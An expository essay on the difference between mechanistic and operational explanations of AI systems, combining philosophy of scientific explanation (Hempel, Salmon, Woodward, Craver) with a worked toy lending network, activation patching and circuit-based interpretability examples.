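# Mechanistic and operational explanations of AI systems

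## Two questions about an AI system: how it works and what to do about it

A mechanistic explanation of an AI system accounts for its behaviour by describing its internal parts, what they do and how they fit together. An operational explanation is information about how to act on or with the system, such as when to rely on an output, how to correct one, or what to change to get a different result. It may or may not describe the system's internals. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds and tests methods for making AI outputs understandable to people, use the word "explanation" for both, and people who ask for an explanation often get the kind that isn't useful to them.

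*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a car's check-engine light to illustrate the difference between how a system works and what to do about it. The light comes on because the car's programming has detected irregular fuel flow, but the driver needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic.

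The same report works through a harder case, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting someone's application to rent a home. One explanation is that the model, a logistic regression, multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. This explanation lists the coefficients and shows that the applicant's numbers give a probability below the threshold. The other explanation is that the applicant has no rental history. An analyst with the coefficients could probably work out the second explanation from the first, but the applicant could not. Only the second suggests something the applicant could do, which is build up a rental history.

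Part of the trouble is technical detail. Broniatowski expects users who know their own field but not machine learning to find a mechanistic account confusing, and developers who lack the users' knowledge to miss what an output means in practice. But a doctorate in machine learning would help a loan applicant only a little, because the applicant and the lender's engineer control different things. The engineer can change the model's coefficients, while the applicant can slowly reduce their debts. An explanation that helps one of them is therefore mostly about things the other can't change, even if it is written in plain English.

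Knowing the mechanism can sometimes even be a hindrance. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the professor of medicine Nigam Shah describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. These visits predict death well but don't cause it, and Shah worries that clinicians who see the model relying on them will stop using it even though it is right. At that point they have to call the family, and for that they only need an operational explanation, such as that nine of the model's last ten predictions of this kind came true, without any account of the mechanism.

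One exception, given by Shah, is a standard calculator of a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, which only multiplies and adds a few facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. An engineer can read the whole mechanism in a few lines, and the same lines give a doctor reason to consider a cholesterol-lowering drug, because cholesterol affects the real risk as well as the score.

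Few modern models are that small. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that no explanation of a large model can be both highly faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the system actually computes, and simple enough for users to follow. It recommends having qualified experts verify the outputs instead of trying to explain black boxes to end users. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) is less pessimistic. It treats being understandable and being faithful as independent properties, so an explanation can be perfectly accurate and still be useless to everyone, but nothing in principle prevents it from being both understandable and faithful. The pessimistic view also depends on the assumption that anything given to a user must be a simplified picture of the mechanism.

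Counterfactual explanations are meant to avoid that assumption. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for the system to give a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving them to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year but would have granted it had they earned £45,000. In the general form, a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had taken other values and all others had stayed the same. This describes how the decision depends on external facts without describing the system's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand", although their aims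 include helping people understand a decision as well as contest it and get a better one in future.

### A lender's model small enough to read

All three kinds of explanation are easier to compare on a single decision, made by a model small enough to write out in two lines. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model as a structure plus a set of parameters. The parameters are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the data, and a model whose parameters have been fixed this way is a trained model. An input feature is a variable the model takes in, such as income. A neural network also has hidden layers between the input and the output. Each layer consists of neurons, or hidden units, and each unit computes a number from the values it receives and passes it on.

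Suppose a lender has a neural network with two inputs, income and debt, and one hidden unit, h, though real networks can have millions. All amounts are in thousands of pounds.

h = max(0, debt − 0.2 × income)

score = income − 5h

The lender approves at a score of 30 or more. The hidden unit computes excess debt, which is any debt above a fifth of income, and outputs zero for anyone who owes less than that. The 0.2 and the 5 are parameters.

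Applicant A has an income of 40 and a debt of 12. A fifth of 40 is 8, so h is 4, the score is 40 − 20 = 20, and the lender refuses. The table shows A's application and two variants of it.

| | Income | Debt | Excess debt h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's application | 40 | 12 | 4 | 20 | refuse |
| Same income, less debt | 40 | 10 | 2 | 30 | approve |
| Same debt, more income | 45 | 12 | 3 | 30 | approve |

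A mechanistic explanation of the refusal goes through the arithmetic. The hidden unit subtracts a fifth of A's income from A's debt, which leaves an excess debt of 4. The output step multiplies this by 5 and subtracts the resulting 20 from A's income, which leaves the score ten points short. Someone with this explanation can also work out other things, such as how a higher income would change A's score. Each extra thousand adds one point directly and another by reducing the excess debt by 0.2, so A gains two points per thousand until the excess is gone.

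Either variant in the table gives a counterfactual explanation. The lender would have approved the loan if A's debt had been 10 instead of 12, with income still at 40, or if A's income had been 45, with debt still at 12. Both statements are true of the same refusal, and neither mentions excess debt.

An operational explanation for A might be an instruction to pay off £2,000 of the debt, wait until the credit record shows the payment, and apply again before anything else changes. The £2,000 comes from the first counterfactual, which is about the numbers that went into the model on the day of the decision. Because the instruction is about what A does next, it also depends on A being able to find £2,000 and on the lender still using the same model.

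The lender's engineer may also want an operational explanation, but a different one from A's. Cutting the multiplier on excess debt from 5 to 2.5 would raise A's score to exactly 30. The engineer should know before trying this that it would also raise the score of everyone else with excess debt. Unlike the advice for A, this advice depends on knowing how the model works internally, so an operational explanation can be technical.

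### What others call the two kinds

"Operational explanation" has no settled meaning. The nearest common phrase is "actionable explanation", which Orgad and colleagues trace largely to research on recourse, meaning actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. That sense is narrower than "operational", since it leaves out a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction. Orgad and colleagues use "actionable" more widely, for any finding about a model that leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as a developer removing bad training data or a user overriding an output. The word "operational" can also confuse readers, because "operational semantics" in computer science describes a program through the steps of its execution, which is closer to a mechanistic explanation.

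"Mechanistic" is somewhat better defined. The term is attached to a research programme, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal mechanisms of trained neural networks by experimenting on their parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the programme's explanations as falsifiable causal accounts of what is really there in the network, and borrows the motto "explaining why by explaining how" from the philosophy of science. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still found that the community had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

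Broniatowski's NIST report draws a distinction close to the one between mechanistic and operational explanation. It defines an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism or implementation that led to an output, and an interpretation as an account that relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. For A, the explanation is the arithmetic that includes h, and the interpretation is something like "you owe too much for someone on your income". The report also describes a loan-recommendation system at five levels, from lowest to highest: the hardware, the computation, the neural network, the credit score and the recommendation. Asking "how?" leads down a level, and asking "why?" leads up one.

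Interpretation in this sense is still not quite operational explanation. Broniatowski draws on a psychological theory that people prefer to base decisions on the least precise description that still makes a meaningful difference. A may well remember "You owe too much", but could not tell from it whether to repay £500 or £2,000, and the lender would refuse again at £500.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by the kind of intervention they support, using the philosopher James Woodward's idea that a cause is something one could manipulate to change its effect. Two axes, mechanistic to social and particular to general, give four types. On the mechanistic side, a Diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model produced this output (A's excess debt lowered the score by 20 points), and an Expectation explanation states a regularity of the model (each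 further thousand of excess debt lowers the score by five). On the social side, an Explication explanation makes the refusal understandable to A, and a Role explanation addresses whether a lender should use such a model for this job and under whose supervision.

This match is also inexact, because an Explication is judged by whether the person understands, and A could understand the refusal completely without knowing what to do about it. Yao puts a contrastive "what-if" tool, the closest thing in the taxonomy to a counterfactual, on the social side, and adds that whatever one tells people should be based on an accurate Diagnostic explanation of the model.

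Researchers use "interpretation" and related terms differently. Broniatowski uses "interpretation" for explanation aimed at the user. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses "interpretability" in its narrower sense for explanation aimed at theorists, and "explainability" for explanation aimed at ordinary people, especially those affected by a system's decisions. Afroogh and colleagues draw much the same distinction. A demand for "interpretable AI" can therefore be a demand for explanations that serve users or for explanations that serve theorists.

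### Whether the counterfactual belongs in between

Yao's condition bears on a disagreement about how the two kinds of explanation depend on each other. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar position to Yao. Its guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, *What goes into an explanation?*, describes everyday reasons as a translation of a technical rationale, an account of how the model's components turn inputs into outputs. An organisation has to know how its algorithm works before it can give those reasons. Wachter and colleagues hold that people can be given useful reasons without any such account. In A's case, they are clearly right about the procedure. A clerk who had never seen the two formulas could find the answer by re-entering A's application with a debt of 11, then of 10.

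The counterfactual therefore seems to be a middle layer, less detailed than a mechanism and more informative than an instruction. Like the mechanistic explanation, it is a true statement about how the model responds. It also gives A a number to aim for, as the operational explanation does. But after finding that a debt of 10 would have been enough, the clerk still does not know whether the model computes an excess debt or weighs debt against income, and A may have no way of reaching that number. It remains to be tested whether a counterfactual really links the mechanism to the action, or only seems to because it has a little in common with each explanation.

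## Where the distinction comes from in the philosophy of science

The philosophers who developed theories of explanation mostly had physics and biology in mind, and they started from prediction. Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, developed from the 1940s onwards ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"), treats an explanation as a sound argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the conclusion describes the thing to explain, the premises are true, and at least one premise is a law of nature that the argument needs. An astronomer can derive the future position of Mars from Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the sun. For Hempel, this explains why Mars ends up there because it shows that the outcome was to be expected. Applicant A's refusal fits the same pattern if the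 lender's two formulas take the place of laws, since a score of 20 follows from an income of 40 and a debt of 12.

The best-known objection to Hempel's account is about a flagpole. One can derive the length of the pole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. One can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, using the same laws. Both arguments meet Hempel's conditions, but only the first explains anything. The lender's arithmetic is also reversible. One can work back from a score of 20 and an income of 40 to an excess debt of 4 and a debt of 12, but the score is not the reason A owes £12,000.

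Wesley Salmon added a case in which the premises are irrelevant. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so Jones fails to get pregnant. Michael Scriven argued that an explanation need not cite a law, since we can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that someone's knee hit the desk. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knee caused the inkwell to tip over tacitly asserts a law connecting such events. Critics mostly concluded that the model had left out causation. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, even though we can infer the pole's height from the shadow.

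### From causal processes to mechanisms

Salmon first tried to use statistics to supply what was missing. On this view, a factor helps explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability, which rules out Jones's pills. But different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. If B causes both A and C, the probabilities can be the same as if A caused B and B caused C.

In 1984 Salmon turned to physical processes. In his account, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, whereas a change to the shape of a moving shadow vanishes unless someone keeps making it. Two processes interact when they meet and both change, as when two cars collide. Explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it (which Salmon called the etiological aspect of explanation) and those that make up the event itself (the constitutive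 aspect).

Salmon's account gets the direction of explanation right but does not identify which features of a process matter. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a billiard cue gives the ball both momentum and a smear of chalk, and the ball carries both to the next collision. Only the momentum explains where the second ball goes, but the idea of a process that carries marks does not distinguish it from the chalk. Salmon's account also struggles with complicated systems. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, whose paths nobody could trace. Even a full record of those paths would omit the important fact that a great many other paths would have produced the same pressure. Similarly, a complete log of every multiplication inside a neural network would include every step without identifying the ones that made a difference.

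The new mechanists, a group of philosophers, started from biology, where universal laws are scarce and scientists mostly explain things by breaking them into parts. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their running example is one neuron signalling to another. The entities are the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors, along with their properties. The activities are what these entities do to bring about change. The first cell releases the molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors and so depolarise the second cell. The organisation is the arrangement in space and time that lets these activities produce a signal. The cells have to be close enough for diffusion to work, and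 the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right rate.

Machamer and colleagues think a description of this sort explains because it leaves no gaps. In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can say what that activity is, the explanation has a gap. They object to Salmon's marks because biologists know much more about how a molecule binds than just that something passed from one thing to another.

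In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen gave a similar definition that adds a purpose. They call a mechanism "a structure performing a function" through its parts, their operations and their organisation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015). Later definitions dropped the requirements of function and regularity to include mechanisms that serve no purpose or run only once.

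The lender's model is a mechanism in all these senses. Its entities are the two inputs, the hidden unit and the output, and its activities are subtracting, cutting off at zero and multiplying. Its organisation matters too, because income reaches the score both directly and through the hidden unit. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the same approach to deep networks and connects it to mechanistic interpretability.

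Carl Craver, the third author of the 2000 paper, later developed the constitutive side of explanation, which Salmon had named but never worked out. For Craver, one thing is at a lower level than another when it is a working part of it, so levels belong to a particular mechanism rather than to nature as a whole. A model that describes only a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modifies them, is a "phenomenal model" and leaves out the mechanism's internal workings.

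Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs about a system's internal workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which identified a role for the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecules that open and close them. Craver judged it only a sketch of a mechanism for that reason. Critics answer that extra detail can make an explanation worse. For example, any single carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most of the cases that any of them cause, and doctors try to get people to stop smoking. Craver and David Kaplan have since said that a constitutive explanation must give some detail about the mechanism but need not give all of it.

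That still leaves open what makes a detail relevant. Machamer and colleagues thought the word "cause" was too abstract to merit a general theory, and preferred specific verbs such as scrape, push and burn. But a cue both pushes a ball and chalks it, and a list of verbs doesn't show which action explains the ball's path. Craver took his answer from James Woodward's theory, which is about control.

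### Explanation as information for control

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that explanatory relationships are those that one could in principle use to manipulate and control things. The thought was not new. R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright had all developed versions of it by 1971, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Woodward made it precise enough to separate good explanations from bad. In the form it took in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y has three components:

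1. a generalisation G, which gives the value of Y for a range of values of X, so that Y = G(X);
2. the actual value of X, namely x, from which it follows that Y = G(x) = y;
3. the requirement that some intervention would change X from x to another value x′, and that G correctly gives the resulting value of Y, namely y′, which is different from y.

Hempel could have accepted the first two, at least where the generalisation is a law, but the third is new. Putting Jones on the pills or taking him off them makes no difference to whether he gets pregnant, so the pills don't explain it. Changing the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the flagpole's height. Wiping the chalk off the ball doesn't change its path, but hitting it harder does, which also answers Hitchcock's objection. In the lender's case, G is the pair of formulas, the actual values are an income of 40 and a debt of 12, and changing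 the debt to 10 would change the score to 30.

Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention. In a drug trial, for example, X might be treatment and Y recovery. First, the intervention must be the only cause of the change in X. Second, the generalisation under test must imply that this change in X will change Y. Third, the intervention must affect Y only through X. A trial violates this condition if patients recover because they know they are getting the drug. Fourth, the intervention must not be correlated with other causes of Y, as it would be if the treated patients were healthier to begin with. This last condition exempts causes on the path from treatment to recovery, such as the death of a bacterium that the drug kills.

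The conditions separate a cause from a reliable sign. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer reading and also brings a storm, so in one sense it is true that if the reading were falling, a storm would come. Woodward imagines someone setting the dial with a random number generator and driving a nail through it to hold it there. This would have no effect on whether a storm came. Woodward calls a counterfactual "active" when an intervention makes its first half true, and only active counterfactuals explain. "If the reading were falling, there would be a storm" is false as an active counterfactual.

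Nancy Cartwright had made the link to action in 1979, using the example of an insurer whose policyholders lived longer on average than other companies' customers. The association was real, but taking out a policy was not a way to live longer. Cartwright argued that facts about associations cannot separate effective strategies from ineffective ones, and that doing so requires causal laws. Woodward's theory can be read as building that point into explanation itself, so that having an explanation already involves knowing something about what would happen if one acted.

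In Woodward's theory, a person can have an explanation without being able to act on it, because an intervention has to be possible only in principle, not in practice, and needn't involve a human being. The law of gravity, for example, explains orbits that nobody will ever alter. So the theory ties explanation to control in general, whereas an operational explanation has to concern something that a particular person can control.

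The definition also doesn't mention anything between X and Y, which is part of its appeal to philosophers who write about black-box AI. A review of *Making Things Happen* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares how several theories would explain one patient's recovery. Hempel would cite a law that the drug makes recovery more likely, and Salmon would want the chemical processes in the patient's body. For Woodward, it is enough that the patient would probably not have recovered without the drug. A randomised trial can establish this even if nobody knows how the drug works, and a doctor can prescribe the drug on that evidence.

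A generalisation that explains in this way may hold only over a limited range. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its variables, and invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, for example, gives the force with which a stretched spring pulls back, but it no longer holds once the spring is stretched so far that it breaks. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward allow that a rule relating water and fertiliser to a plant's height is explanatory, but only minimally, because it holds over such a narrow range of conditions.

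The main philosophical objection is that defining causation through interventions is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward replies that testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge only about other things, such as whether the intervention affects Y by another route. According to the review, this explains how to test causal claims but not what they mean. The problem has little practical importance for software, because the clerk who re-enters A's application with a lower debt can be fairly sure that nothing else has changed.

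### Whose question, and what the machine is for

Woodward's theory does not specify which of the many things that would have changed an outcome an explanation should mention. Bas van Fraassen had argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the choice depends on the question. In his view, an explanation answers a why-question, and a why-question contains a contrast. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor is warped and another is not, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. Context determines both the contrast and the kind of answer that is relevant, such as the cause of the warping or the purpose of the shape in a power station. A good answer must be true and favour what happened over the alternatives in the contrast.

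This applies to A's situation, where two questions about the same model and arithmetic have different answers. A new debt may explain why the lender refused this application and not last year's. The lender refused A but approved a neighbour with the same debt because of income.

Van Fraassen went further and suggested that the direction of explanation depends on context. In his story, a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but the builder chose the height to cast a shadow of exactly that length, so the shadow also seems to explain the tower. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for such a shadow explains the height, and that a wish can be an ordinary cause. They also objected that van Fraassen put no limits on relevance, so the position of the stars could "explain" the time of someone's death to anyone who thought astrology was relevant. Van Fraassen can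 appeal to current science to exclude the stars, but then science, rather than the person's interests, mostly determines what is relevant. These objections don't refute the more modest claim that a person's interests determine which question an explanation has to answer, and this is the claim an account of operational explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "pragmatic" can mean either useful for some human goal or dependent on a particular audience. Woodward's theory is pragmatic in the first sense, because it is useful for manipulation, and van Fraassen's is pragmatic in the second, but advice to A has to be pragmatic in both.

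The word "operational" has a separate source in Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who wrote about machines in the 1950s and 1960s. He used "operational principle" to mean the way a machine's parts, each performing its own function, combine to achieve the machine's purpose. Physics and chemistry can explain why a clock has stopped, but even a complete atomic description would not reveal that the clock was meant to tell the time, or that stopping was therefore a failure. Despite its name, an operational principle is largely about parts and their organisation, and much of it would count as mechanism under Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, which includes function. Polanyi adds that someone using a machine needs to know what counts as working properly, and that this knowledge can't come from physics. The lender's formulas, for example, could also be used to rank people for a mailing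 list, where a low score would be harmless, but the arithmetic would not show that difference.

Operational explanation is different from Percy Bridgman's operationalism, the view that the meaning of a scientific concept such as length lies in the operations used to measure it.

### Whether a regularity can explain without a mechanism

People outside the company that built an AI system often have only its inputs and outputs, but by changing the inputs they may find a rule that the outputs follow. For the lender's model, one such rule is that anyone who owes more than a fifth of their income gets a score of twice their income minus five times their debt, and everyone else gets a score equal to their income. A's score is therefore 80 − 60 = 20. The rule is exactly right, though it does not use excess debt. On Woodward's definition it can explain A's refusal, because it correctly gives the scores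 A would have received with other incomes and debts. We might expect a mechanist to answer that the rule describes what the model does but does not explain it.

Philosophers have had this argument over "phenomenological laws". *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) shows that the term covers very different things. Some only record that two things go together, like low tide and high tide, neither of which causes the other. Nobody in the debate thinks these laws are explanatory. The hard cases are laws that name real causes but follow from something more fundamental. The standard example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a quantity of gas without describing what its molecules are doing.

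Woodward (in 2017) and Michael Rescorla (in 2018) both argued that mechanists have to dismiss laws of this kind, and with them a lot of good science. Rescorla's example is the psychology of perception, where Bayesian models treat the visual system as estimating what is in a scene from the light on the retina and prior expectations. Such a model can be used to work out how someone's estimate would have differed with different light or past experience, without describing neurons. Woodward's example is a type of artificial neural network that recovers a whole memory from part of it. Neuroscientists use these networks to explain how people do the same, though the networks omit most of the biology. Woodward thinks they explain it if they capture the dependencies in the real brain, whether or not they count as mechanistic.

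Siegel and Craver reply that this misstates what mechanists such as Craver, Kaplan and Stuart Glennan believe, and that whether a law explains something depends on what one is trying to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps to explain why, because she raised the temperature and the law gives the effect of temperature on volume. This is an etiological explanation, and mechanists who accept Woodward's theory of causes have no objection to it. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates the question in mathematics. It is no better than saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". Answering this question requires a constitutive explanation, which has to involve the molecules.

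They treat the other two cases in the same way. A Bayesian model can help to explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule. A memory network that only reproduces the brain's inputs and outputs is a phenomenal model, but one whose structure matches the real mechanism's organisation is a constitutive explanation, even if a sketchy one.

This seems right as a way of sorting the questions, though some philosophers did hold the view that the critics attacked. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that Salmon rejected the gas law as an explanation, and they say that Peter Machamer and Jim Bogen also pitted mechanisms against Woodward's counterfactuals. In a 2000 paper, Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver called it "artificial and impoverished" to describe mechanisms solely in terms of things like properties, inputs and outputs. Their remark is about describing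 mechanisms, not explaining events, but a reader could easily take it for the stronger view.

A second lender shows why the difference between the questions matters in practice. This lender's model has no unit for excess debt. It computes two numbers, the applicant's income and twice the income minus five times the debt, and returns the lower one. It gives every applicant the same score as the first lender's model, so the same rule is true of both. The difference does not matter to A, who would have been approved at either lender with a debt of 10. It does matter to an engineer who wants to be more lenient and halves the 5. At the first lender, A's score rises to 30. At the second, the two numbers for A become 40 and 80 − 30 = 50, so the score rises to 40. The rule explains A's refusal equally well at both lenders, but the engineer cannot use it to predict the effect of changing a model's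 internals.

Knowing the mechanism can also help someone predict when a rule will stop holding. Woodward suggested to Siegel and Craver that facts about the mechanism are among the background conditions that must hold for a generalisation to be true. They agree, but point out that there are many more such conditions than parts of the mechanism. Somebody who knows how a spring is made has a better chance of guessing where Hooke's law will fail than somebody who has only stretched the spring a little. So a person who relies on a regularity can have a reason to care about the mechanism even if they never intend to change it.

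However, Woodward's theory does not by itself show how to find the mechanism. Its interventions relate one variable to another, and it is not obvious that a part is related to its whole in this way. Siegel and Craver describe three experiments on memory that can each give a positive result without revealing anything about how memory works. A brain region may become active whenever people recall something only because it lies downstream of the regions responsible for recall. Removing a region may destroy the ability to recall because the tissue next to it swells. Stimulating a region may produce memories because the activity spreads to neighbouring regions. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for deciding when a part contributes to what the whole does, some based on interventions and some not, but have not agreed on one.

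## How a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is built

Neural network researchers also have to find out which parts contribute to the network's behaviour, but they can experiment much more freely than brain researchers. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that these researchers already know every parameter, can change any internal value exactly, and can observe all the effects. They still have to work out what the network does with its parameters, which usually takes five steps: choosing the behaviour to explain, splitting the network into candidate parts, guessing what each part does, changing the parts to test the guess, and checking that the resulting account predicts new cases.

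### Working out what the lender's hidden unit does

Suppose a new engineer at the lender can run the model and overwrite any value inside it, but has not read the two formulas. The engineer wants to explain A's refusal, and measures it by the score of 20. The candidate parts are the hidden unit h and the direct route from income to the score. After running a few trial applications, the engineer notices that h tends to be higher for people with more debt, and guesses that h measures debt.

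The standard way to test such a guess is activation patching. An activation is the value that a unit takes for a particular input. The engineer runs the network on someone else's application (the donor's), records the activation of h, and then reruns A's application with the donor's value in place of A's. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal. Donor B has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, which give an h of 0. Replacing A's 4 with this 0 raises A's score from 20 to 40 and changes the refusal to an approval. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the effect of a part as the normal result minus the patched one. Here the effect is 20 − 40 = −20, so A's value of h lowered the score by 20 points.

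This shows that h affects the refusal, but B differs from A in both debt and debt relative to income, so h could measure either. Two more donors separate these possibilities.

| Source of h | Income | Debt | h | A's score with this h | Decision on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 4 | 20 | refuse |
| Donor B | 40 | 8 | 0 | 40 | approve |
| Donor C | 60 | 12 | 0 | 40 | approve |
| Donor D | 20 | 8 | 4 | 20 | refuse |

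C has the same debt as A, so if h measured debt, swapping in C's value would not have changed A's score. The engineer drops that guess and instead guesses that h measures the part of a debt above a fifth of income. D owes less than A but has the same excess debt, so swapping in D's value should leave A's score at 20, and it does. Causal scrubbing is a systematic version of this test. Researchers swap in activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

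The account also has to work for applicants the engineer has not tried. It correctly predicts a score of 30 for someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 14. Someone with an income of 40 and no debt is a harder test. An engineer who had missed that h never falls below zero would expect an h of −8 and a score of 80, but the model returns 40.

Patching addresses one of the problems in Siegel and Craver's memory experiments, where a brain region was active only because it lay downstream of the regions responsible for the memory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, adapts three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activation misrepresent the property. A region that is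 merely downstream can meet the first condition without the second. The hidden unit meets all three, and patching in B's value made it misrepresent A, so the model treated A as someone with no excess debt.

The size of an effect depends on the replacement, which may be a donor's value, an average or zero. A donor with an h of 2 would have raised A's score by only 10 points, so a measure of how much a part contributes means little unless it specifies the replacement.

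### Circuits in larger networks

In a network with millions of units, the engineer would first have to find the parts worth testing. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the model's neurons, work on each token's list separately. Both add their results to these lists, where later parts of the model can use them.

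A circuit is a set of such parts, and the connections between them, that together contribute to some behaviour. The textbook example is continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "blue" after "red green blue red green". In a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, researchers found that a head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's list, so the list for "blue" contains a trace of "green". When the model reaches the second "green", a head in the next layer (an induction head) finds the list with that trace and uses it to predict "blue". The same principle holds in larger models, according to Barez and colleagues, but the mechanism is more complicated.

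Software can do much of the searching. One method works back from the output, patching connections one at a time and deleting those that make little difference. This requires a separate run of the model for every connection. A faster method estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can miss effects that depend on several connections together. Other methods replace the MLPs with approximations that are easier to interpret and trace a single prompt through them, so the result covers only what the approximations capture of the original model.

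Once researchers have a circuit, they can test whether it is necessary for the behaviour by removing it, and whether it is sufficient by keeping it and patching everything else. h is necessary for A's refusal but not sufficient. If the engineer keeps A's h of 4 and replaces the income on the direct route with C's 60, the score is 60 − 20 = 40 and the lender approves. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They give no source for that range, so it is best read as an informed impression. One reason for the shortfall is that networks often have several routes to the same output, and parts outside the main circuit may handle unusual cases.

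### The case for studying the whole network

Most methods in explainable AI take much less work than a mechanistic explanation. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model around one prediction to show which input features mattered most to it. Kästner and Crook call the usual approach "divide-and-conquer" because researchers develop many separate methods and match each to the situations it suits. They accept that this works for narrow questions, such as what a rejected applicant could change. But they argue that no collection of such answers explains how the system works, and that people need such an explanation to anticipate what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.

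Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential pixels would pick out the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it more than on the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

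Someone who had seen the apple mistaken for a phone could also have found the rule by trying other labels, without looking inside the network. But knowing the mechanism gives people a reason to try labels in the first place, which helps because nobody can test every possible image.

Kästner and Crook use as their model a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that Chris Olah and colleagues published in the journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. The team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, and sorted the neurons into families by what they seemed to detect, such as curves. They followed the connections of the apparent curve detectors back towards the input and found that detectors for fine stripes feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. To rule out the possibility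 that the neurons recognised particular curved objects, the team drew artificial curves with various colours and fills, and the neurons responded to them all. Finally, one team member set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same scheme, and its responses closely resembled those of the original neurons.

Rabiza describes the same study in terms that philosophers developed for biology. Decomposition breaks a system into parts or sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part, and recomposition puts the parts back together in a working model. Recomposition is the most demanding step, because it is fairly easy to find an explanation that fits some pictures of neurons but much harder to use it to build a network that behaves like the original. Rabiza also expects mechanistic explanations to yield counterfactual ones, and thinks mechanistic explanations can serve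 different audiences because they can describe a mechanism at several levels, from single units to a rough overview.

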